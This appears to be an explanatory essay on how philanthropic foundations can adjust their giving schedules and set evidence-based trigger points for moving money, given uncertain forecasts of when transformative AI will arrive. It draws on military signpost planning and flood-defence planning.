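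Each side accepts some of the other's arguments. MacAskill would still fund today's best opportunities, which he estimates at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and he thinks the best spending will often be the kind that prepares funders to give faster later. He also worries that good philanthropy may depend on learning from real projects in sequence, which no amount of AI labour could speed up.

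Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explains that Arrow and Fisher's analysis of option value assumed information would arrive whether or not a landowner developed their land. Timeline forecasts arrive regardless of what a foundation funds. But a foundation learns which organisations are effective, and how to run large grants, mostly by making grants, so waiting teaches it very little about either.

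For a donor to global health, the cost of holding money depends on what the world will need after AI arrives. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025), a biologist who gives to that cause, reasons that he should give now because he won't be around to help anyone in 2040 if superintelligence goes badly, and nobody will need his help much if it goes well.

On that view, each year of waiting reduces the expected value of held money by the annual probability that transformative AI arrives. Ord's figures imply about 4% a year for the next five years, so held money would need an annual return of a little over 4% to break even. Todd's odds imply about 15% a year until the end of 2029, so the return would have to be almost 18%. This calculation applies to grants that do good quickly, such as buying malaria nets. A grant that needs ten years would probably lose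 most of its value too if AI arrived in year three, so a funder loses less by holding that money back.

### How much new timelines would change a spending plan

Cook and Corlouer also estimated how spending should depend on timelines. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best spending rate in their model was about 30% of the funder's capital a year this decade if the median date for AGI was 2030, and about 12% if it was 2040. Cook says he spent as little as five minutes thinking about some of the inputs, and they are now badly out of date. They include the $17 billion fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, which disappeared the next month when his company FTX collapsed, and an assumption that the available capital was growing at 20% a year.

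The model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* gives much lower rates. Its best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even with an aggressive timeline. In both models, shorter timelines call for faster spending, but the choice of model changes the recommended rate more than a ten-year difference in timelines does.

In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (December 2022), Cook used the same framework to work out how much a funder would gain by correcting its timelines. He took two scenarios, a short one with a median of 2027 and a medium one with a median of 2039, which was the Metaculus forecast at the time. He compared the best plan under the funder's old beliefs with the best plan under its new ones, judging both by the new beliefs.

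A funder that moved from near certainty in the medium scenario to near certainty in the short one and changed its plan to match gained 40%. One that moved in the opposite direction gained 20%. Changes of less than 10 percentage points in the probability of either scenario gained almost nothing, and even a move from 40% to 60% made little difference.

The 40% and 20% figures are less reliable than the finding about small changes. Cook attributes the larger gain to funders who wrongly believed in medium timelines in his summary, but to those who wrongly believed in short ones in his results section. He was also less confident in these numbers than in his earlier work on spending rates. The short scenario is also partly out of date, since it gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2025.

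Small corrections are worth so little because, in general, small changes in spending near the best plan barely affect the result. The loss from planning with the wrong probability therefore grows roughly with the square of the error. If an error of 100 percentage points causes a 40% loss, an error of 10 points causes a loss of about 0.4%.

When a funder instead chooses between separate grants, new information changes the decision only if it moves the probability past the point at which another grant becomes better. In the two-grant example that point is 62.5%, so a small update has no value to a funder at 40% but can matter to one close to 62.5%.

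Cook found that the largest gains from better information about timelines were about as large as the gain from correcting the AI safety community's spending rate, which he thought was too low even for medium timelines. By his estimates, funders could have done about as much good by immediately spending faster as by learning which scenario was true.

### Money may do more good in some scenarios than others

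A funder has to consider both how likely each scenario is and how much good a dollar can do if it comes true. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor call the second factor "leverage" in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). This rough research note compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

MacAskill and Taylor question the common assumption that money does most good if AI comes soon, when fewer others are working on the problem and the danger is greater. They argue that longer timelines leave more time for resources to grow and for researchers to understand the problem. They also think preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future is likely to go well in other respects.

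Taylor and MacAskill each guessed how the future would go in other respects, such as whether a handful of people would seize power. Taylor's guesses imply that a future without an AI takeover would be 29% more valuable if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027, and MacAskill's imply it would be 54% more valuable. On MacAskill's figures, someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk in that scenario by more than about 1.5 points.

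Experienced researchers and policymakers might meet that standard, because they can start work today. Funders probably can't, because new projects could hardly absorb tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027. MacAskill and Taylor therefore advise funders who want to prevent a takeover to concentrate on timelines closer to 2035, unless they think 2027 is much more likely. But MacAskill and Taylor say the comparison between short and medium timelines could have reversed if they had made their estimates on a different day.

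Leverage also affects how much a signal is worth. Suppose that in the two-grant example every dollar did twice as much good if AI arrived early, so that A yielded 4 and B yielded 10. A would still be the better choice today, at 7.6. But B would be better once early arrival became more than 45% likely, and the 80% signal would justify a delay cost of about 15%, up from 5%. If every dollar did half as much good in the early case, B would be the better choice only above 77%, and the signal would be worthless because it can't raise the probability that far.

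A funder could spend years refining its probability that transformative AI will arrive early, while the value of that work depends on a guess about leverage, which the funder can think about without waiting.

### Why many slow projects survive short timelines

The five-year book project in Ord's Forethought essay has a 20% chance of coming too late, so it loses only a fifth of its expected value. It remains the best choice if, before accounting for that risk, it was at least 1.25 times as good as the quickest alternative. If the chance of coming too late were 50%, it would have to be twice as good.

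Ord thinks people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines. If a slow project is three times as good as the alternative, switching makes sense only if the probability that AI will arrive before the project pays off is above 67%.

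The one-fifth loss applies to a project whose benefits arrive after about five years. A project whose benefits come mostly after 2038, Ord's median date for transformative AI, would lose about half its value or more. A new research field or movement could easily be such a project, because it keeps growing for decades. Someone who accepts the November forecast by Kokotajlo and his colleagues would heavily discount even a two-year project.

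Ord's other adjustment favours urgent work. He thinks the extra value of working on AI safety and governance while they are neglected sometimes outweighs the risk of finishing too late. A funder can account for this now, without knowing more about when transformative AI will arrive.

### Whether more timeline research is worth paying for

Some people who work on AI risk think the field spends too much time on timelines. They argue that a plan that changes with every forecast is fragile, and that people sometimes drop a good project that would peak in 2029, then spend months finding a faster but worse one. Cook's finding that small updates hardly matter supports their view.

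The case for giving now is stronger when a funder can find grants that do well under any timeline. Suppose a third grant, C, yields 9 if AI arrives late and 5 if it arrives early. Its expected yield is 7.4 at today's odds, which is more than the 7.16 the funder would get by waiting three years for the 80% signal and then choosing between A and B, even if waiting had no downside.

Such grants may be easier to find than better forecasts. Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, gives an example from his work on meat alternatives. If AI will soon speed up the science of growing meat from cells, regulation could become the main obstacle, so funding policy work looks better. He compares funders who ignore AI with the global health and climate funders who, he says, failed to prepare for a second Trump presidency even though it had about a 50% chance.

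But the dates sometimes matter, despite the argument against timeline research. Conrad can favour policy work only because he thinks AI may come soon. Today's forecasts also differ by much more than 10 points. A funder who switched from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel to Kokotajlo's group would raise their estimate of the probability of AGI by 2028 from a few percent to roughly even odds, the kind of change that Cook found valuable. Forecasts can also persuade governments to prepare, a benefit that Cook's model leaves out.

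A quick answer would be worth more to a funder than the same answer after three years. In the two-grant example, a funder with $100 million could pay up to about $5 million for an immediate 80% signal, and a funder with $1 million could pay up to about $50,000. Few small foundations could buy much useful research for $50,000, but several could share the cost, because a forecast doesn't lose its value when more people read it.

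## How could a funder set trigger points for moving money?

Better forecasts are useful to a funder only if somebody acts on them, and people easily find reasons to delay. Military planners and flood engineers have tried to solve this problem by writing down in advance what would make them change a plan. A foundation can borrow most of their method, but it will probably have far less time to respond to AI than engineers have to respond to rising seas.

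### Signposts in military planning

The American research institute RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) divides the method into five steps. Planners list the important assumptions behind an existing plan, work out which could fail, and choose signposts that would show them failing. They then plan shaping actions, which are meant to control whether an assumption fails, and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it does. Dewar's later book of the same name calls the most important assumptions "load-bearing".

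A foundation's plan to fund a new research field depends on transformative AI not arriving before the field has produced most of its benefits. One foundation can do little to change when transformative AI arrives, so it mostly needs hedges, such as a cash reserve and early contact with people who could use money at short notice.

A good signpost must be hard to misread and hard to fake. In one Army exercise, planners imagined the United Nations replacing the United States as the world's policeman. A single UN peacekeeping mission would not have shown this shift, so someone had to judge how many missions would. A funder faces the same problem with a single record score on an AI test. The Army also had to worry about enemies sending false signals, and the nearest equivalent for a funder is an AI company choosing which results to publish.

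RAND's method includes a test of whether to wait for a signpost. Planners can safely wait if they expect a warning that leaves them enough time to respond. If they expect no warning, they can wait only if they could still respond quickly after the assumption had failed. Otherwise they should consider acting now. A funder might be able to wait before buying computing time for an existing safety team, but could not safely wait to found an organisation that needs three years to become useful if the warning came one year ahead.

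Dewar and colleagues retell a story from a book by Peter Schwartz about a success at the oil company Shell. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the Troll gas field, which made sense only if gas prices stayed high. An informal European limit of 35% on Soviet gas's share of the market helped keep them high. Shell's planners therefore watched for a political thaw and named people who might lead it, including Mikhail Gorbachev. They also cut the platform's cost and avoided buying oil companies at high prices. When oil prices later collapsed, Shell could buy reserves for half their price six months earlier.

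This is weak evidence for the method, because people retell the cases in which planning worked. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method effective.

### Lead times in flood defence

Flood engineers pay more attention to timing. They use a method called adaptive policy pathways, in which a plan is a sequence of actions that each work until conditions pass a certain point. Engineers must start the next action before then, so they work backwards to find the latest date they can decide on it.

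*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes how the Dutch Delta Programme, which protects the Netherlands from floods and water shortages, chose its signposts. Measurements close to the cause, such as sea level, usually give earlier and clearer signals than measurements of harm, such as flood damage, which also depends on how much people build. But officials find damage more convincing, so the programme monitors both.

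The choice of measurement can shift the timing of a warning by a decade. In simulations of a world that warms by 4 °C by 2100, a statistically significant trend in the yearly rainfall deficit typically appeared between about 2025 and 2035, while a trend in average summer river flow appeared between about 2035 and 2045. For AI, unemployment would probably change too late to be a useful trigger because it is close to the harm. Computing power and the speed of research are closer to the cause.

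Haasnoot and colleagues also match the strength of a signal to the cost of the response. They suggest treating a trend with a p-value below 5% as strong and one with a p-value of up to 25% as weak. Weak signals can justify research and preparation, while expensive defences usually need strong ones. When the Delta Programme saw signs that sea-level rise might accelerate, it paid for more research but did not yet change its plan.

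London's flood plan shows how this works over several decades. Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, explain that planners first choose an indicator, such as sea level, and a threshold at which they will need a new defence. They project when the indicator will reach the threshold, then subtract the lead time for planning and building the defence to get the date by which they must decide. Because the projection is uncertain, they decide earlier than their best estimate requires. One threshold is 70 closures of the Thames Barrier a year. More than that would make the barrier less reliable, so the planners would raise the defences upriver.

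The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists what changed at the plan's first full review. London still needs an improved or new barrier by 2070, but the agency must now choose one by 2040 instead of 2050, to leave time for planning and approval. The agency also now allows 10 to 15 years to plan higher defences downstream, up from 5. The original plan underestimated how long the response would take, and a foundation that has never had to spend a large sum quickly could easily make the same mistake.

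*Taking an adaptive approach* commits the Environment Agency to checking its indicators every five years and updating the plan every ten. The agency added a summary of its 15-year review to *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) in August 2026. Five years would be far too long between reviews of AI, because time horizons would double almost 17 times if they kept doubling every 3.6 months.

### Finding the probability at which the choice flips

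A funder should start by stating the assumption behind a grant precisely enough to give it a probability. For example, a funder who has defined "transformative" can give a probability to "Transformative AI will not arrive within ten years of this grant", but "AI will not arrive too soon" is too vague.

The ten years should run from the date of each new grant. Suppose transformative AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year if it has not arrived already, which gives a 40% chance within ten years. After three years without arrival, the chance that it arrives by the original deadline has fallen to 30%, but the chance within ten years of a new grant is still 40%. A rule tied to the original deadline would gradually favour slow projects even though nobody had learned anything about the pace of AI.

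Next, the funder works out how high the probability must be before another grant becomes better. In the earlier two-grant example, the slow grant yields 10 if AI arrives late and 2 if it arrives early, and the quick grant always yields 5. If p is the probability of early arrival, the slow grant's expected yield is:

10(1 − p) + 2p = 10 − 8p

This equals the quick grant's 5 when p is 5/8, or 62.5%. The slow grant is better below that point and the quick one above it.

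Comparing two mistakes gives the same threshold. If the funder moves to the quick grant and AI arrives late, the funder loses 10 − 5 = 5 units from a false alarm. If the funder stays with the slow grant and AI arrives early, the funder loses 5 − 2 = 3 units from a missed alarm. The threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the two losses, 5/(5 + 3). If the loss from a missed alarm were larger than the loss from a false one, the funder should move when the probability of early AI is still below 50%.

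The funder can work out how much evidence the move requires by converting probabilities to odds. A 40% probability is odds of 2 to 3, and 62.5% is odds of 5 to 3. Evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, so the funder needs a ratio of (5/3)/(2/3) = 2.5. A result with a 50% chance of appearing if AI is near and a 20% chance if it is far off would be just strong enough.

A funder that moves at exactly 62.5% should expect 37.5% of its moves to be false alarms. That rate is acceptable in this example because a rule strict enough to prevent false alarms would miss too many early arrivals.

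Moving money also has costs. Suppose that switching between the grants in either direction wastes 10% of the money. The funder should then leave the slow grant only when the forecast is above about 69%, where 10 − 8p equals 4.5, and return to it only when the forecast is below about 56%. The gap between these levels keeps the funder from moving money back and forth when the forecast wobbles around 62.5%.

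### Counting each piece of evidence once

Two signposts with likelihood ratios of 1.6 each seem to be enough for this funder to move money, because their combined ratio of 2.56 (1.6 × 1.6) would raise its probability from 40% to 63%. But multiplying the ratios assumes the signposts are independent. If they always rise together because they measure the same models, the second adds nothing and the probability reaches only 52%.

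Most pairs of AI signposts fall between these extremes. Suppose that once the first has risen, the second has a 90% chance of rising if AI is near and an 80% chance if it is not. The second has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125, which brings the combined ratio to 1.8 and the probability that AI is near to about 55%. A funder that counted both signposts in full would overestimate that probability and move its money too soon.

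Haasnoot and colleagues recommend using several signposts, since one is rarely convincing in a complex system, but warn that planners must correct for correlation between them. A funder can do this simply by sorting signposts into groups and counting each group once. METR's time horizons, Epoch AI's index and mathematics tests belong together because one strong model raises all three. Measured research speed could form a second group and AI revenue a third. The groups still overlap, because better models increase revenue, so the funder should ask how surprising the revenue would be to someone who already knew the test scores.

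### Setting levels early enough

A trigger level should mark when to start preparing, which may be long before the money is needed. Suppose a foundation wants urgent projects to be fully staffed when AI reaches a 50% time horizon of one work year, or 2,000 hours, and needs 12 months to find and fund them. The calculation starts from GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about 40 hours in September 2026.

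| Doubling time | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours | Foundation must decide by | Horizon at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | May 2028 | May 2027 | About 200 hours |
| 7 months | End of 2029 | End of 2028 | About 600 hours |

Under the London method, the foundation should prepare for the faster trend and set its trigger at a horizon of 200 hours. METR may be unable to measure a horizon that long reliably, so if nobody has published a trustworthy measurement by May 2027, the foundation should decide then on other evidence.

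The foundation must also choose how much money to move. If it can fund only one grant, it has to move everything, but most foundations can fund both kinds of work. Suppose each doubling of spending on a field does the same amount of good, and this foundation is the only funder of both fields. With the yields above, the best share of the budget for slow work is (10 − 8p)/(15 − 8p), where p is the probability of early arrival. That share is 58% when p is 40%, 50% when p is 62.5%, and 42% when p is 80%, so doubling p from 40% to 80% moves only about a sixth of the budget.

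### A sample rule

A hypothetical foundation has $100 million, with $60 million set aside for slow grants, $20 million for quick ones and $20 million as a reserve. It estimates a 40% chance of transformative AI within ten years. Every six months, it checks three groups of signposts and asks a panel of outside forecasters for a new probability. All the levels in the two tables are illustrative.

| Group | Suggests AI is near | Suggests AI is far off |
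|---|---|---|
| Tests | METR's time horizon doubles every 4 months or faster for a year | It doubles more slowly than every 7 months for a year |
| Research speed | An outside evaluator finds progress at a leading company more than twice as fast as before for a year, and publishes the evidence | The evaluator finds a speed-up of 1.3 times or less |
| Revenue | AI developers' audited revenue grows more than 4x in a year | It grows less than 2x while chips are plentiful |

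| What the foundation finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| One group suggests AI is near | Spends up to $500,000 on finding urgent projects and moves no other money |
| Two groups suggest AI is near at two reviews running, and the panel's probability is above 70% | Commits $10 million of the reserve to urgent work within six months, starts no new slow grants and honours existing ones |
| Two groups suggest AI is far off at two reviews running, no pause or war explains it, and the panel's probability is below 25% | Commits $10 million of the reserve to slow grants over two years |
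| A test reaches its ceiling, or a company withholds the evidence | Ignores that reading and chooses a replacement within three months |

If a move wastes a tenth of the money, leaving the slow grant becomes worthwhile at 69%, just below the 70% level. The slow grants already look better at 40%, so the 25% level is where the foundation no longer wants so large a hedge against early arrival.

Before adopting the rule, the foundation should test it on past data. If the rule would have triggered shifts of money in both directions within a single year, it is probably reacting to noise.

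The trigger for late arrival needs as much care as the one for early arrival. In his Forethought essay, Ord expects some people to dismiss short timelines once 2027 has passed without incident, because the media treated a scenario set in that year as a firm prediction. But most published timelines left plenty of room for later dates. The foundation should therefore release money only if there is evidence that progress has slowed, not just because a famous date has passed.

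### How trigger rules fail

Frequent checks produce false alarms. If a signpost has a 5% chance of giving a false positive each quarter, it has a 46% chance of giving at least one in three years. Requiring two positive readings in a row before moving money cuts the chance of a false alarm over that period to under 3%, if the errors are independent. But a badly designed test could be wrong in the same way both times, and waiting for a second reading delays the decision by three months.

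A test can also become useless before scores on it reach the trigger. FrontierMath Tier 4 was useful for only fourteen months, so a foundation that reviewed its signposts every two years could have missed that period entirely. Someone needs the authority to replace a signpost and should record why the new trigger level is equivalent to the old one.

Moving money abruptly harms grantees, who may have hired staff or signed leases. A foundation that makes three-year grants with evenly staggered start dates can redirect a third of its spending each year as grants end, without breaking any promises. It can use its reserve for anything more urgent. Publicly preparing to leave a field can also do harm, because it may drive away the researchers the foundation hoped to keep. Dewar and colleagues compare a badly handled hedge to backing away from a wild animal, which may provoke the attack.

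Several foundations might also react to the same reading. Suppose urgent work receives $50 million a year and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total. If one foundation adds $10 million, the next dollar does 83% as much good as before, but if ten foundations each add $10 million, it does only a third as much. A quick grant that yielded 5 would then yield 1.7, which is less than the slow grant yields even when AI arrives early. The slow fields would also lose ten funders at once. Foundations can reduce this risk by telling each other their planned moves and agreeing on a total.

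Ord wants governments and universities to do more to prepare for early AI, but he thinks the people already working on AI risk are hedging strongly and may even be betting on early arrival. A foundation should therefore look at everyone's spending before deciding which way to move its own.

Organisations also abandon rules that become burdensome. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in a new version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that month. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

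Anthropic changed the pledge even though it was public. There is a case for the change, since a pause by one company might give the lead to a less careful rival. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge, so it could have included an exception for this case from the start. A foundation has no rival that gains when it keeps its word, but its board may still doubt the evidence when it has to release $10 million.

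The Environment Agency also changed its deadlines, but it did so at a planned review, years before they fell due, and published its reasons. A foundation could similarly change trigger levels only at its yearly review, with each change taking effect six months later. Nobody could then change a trigger in the week a reading reached it. An emergency exception would still be sensible, but anyone who uses it should have to explain why in writing.

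### Triggers, gradual rebalancing and scheduled reviews

Gradual rebalancing avoids sudden moves by changing the budget a little whenever the forecast changes. It suits a foundation that can fund both kinds of work, which doesn't need to change its budget sharply at 62.5%. But staff may spend their time reacting to noise. Cook found that changes of less than 10 percentage points are worth almost nothing, which suggests that staff should ignore small movements.

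Scheduled reviews are simpler still. Some people involved in the Delta Programme doubted that it needed a separate warning system, because it already updated its plans every six years. Their doubt was reasonable, since the sea rarely changes much between reviews. Ord advises people who take long timelines seriously to spend less time following daily AI news, and a fixed review date makes that easier. But a review can end with everyone agreeing to wait for the next one, which is harder when a written trigger requires a decision.

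Most foundations would probably do best to combine scheduled reviews with triggers. They could review the budget every six months, rebalance only when the forecast has moved by at least 10 points, and keep triggers for decisions that cannot wait or that people will be tempted to postpone, such as releasing a reserve. A small foundation without its own forecasters could use the same rule with published forecasts, as long as it checks that they all use its definition of transformative AI.

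### How grantmakers weigh early and late arrival

A trigger also depends on how much good money does in each case. In *Timelines to what?*, tlevin (2026) argues that people should plan around when the most important decisions about AI will be made and how much they can influence those decisions. tlevin starts with rough figures from Ryan Greenblatt, which put 15% of the importance of these decisions before 2029, 25% in 2029 to 2032, 20% in 2033 to 2036 and 40% later. tlevin then assumes that work does three times as much good if the decisions come before 2029 as it does if they come in 2029 to 2036, and a third as much if they come after 2036. This weighting raises the share before 2029 from 15% to 44% and lowers the share after 2036 from 40% to 13%.

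These weights could reverse a funding decision without any news about AI. If every dollar does three times as much good when AI arrives early, the threshold in the two-grant example falls from 62.5% to about 36%, so a funder who sees a 40% chance of early AI should already prefer the quick grant.

The threefold figure is very uncertain. It adapts answers to a slightly different question in an internal 2024 survey by CG, presumably the large grantmaker Coefficient Giving, and tlevin warns that the numbers are "quite possibly" totally wrong. The post is one writer's argument about how to divide effort given today's beliefs, not a grantmaking policy, and it doesn't set a level at which a grantmaker should move money.

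Donors who give through Coefficient Giving, GiveWell, Founders Pledge or Longview Philanthropy could ask each of them how likely early transformative AI would have to be for it to change its grants. They should also ask how much more or less good each grantmaker expects a dollar to do if transformative AI arrives early, because a grantmaker that hasn't estimated this may have set its threshold too high or too low.
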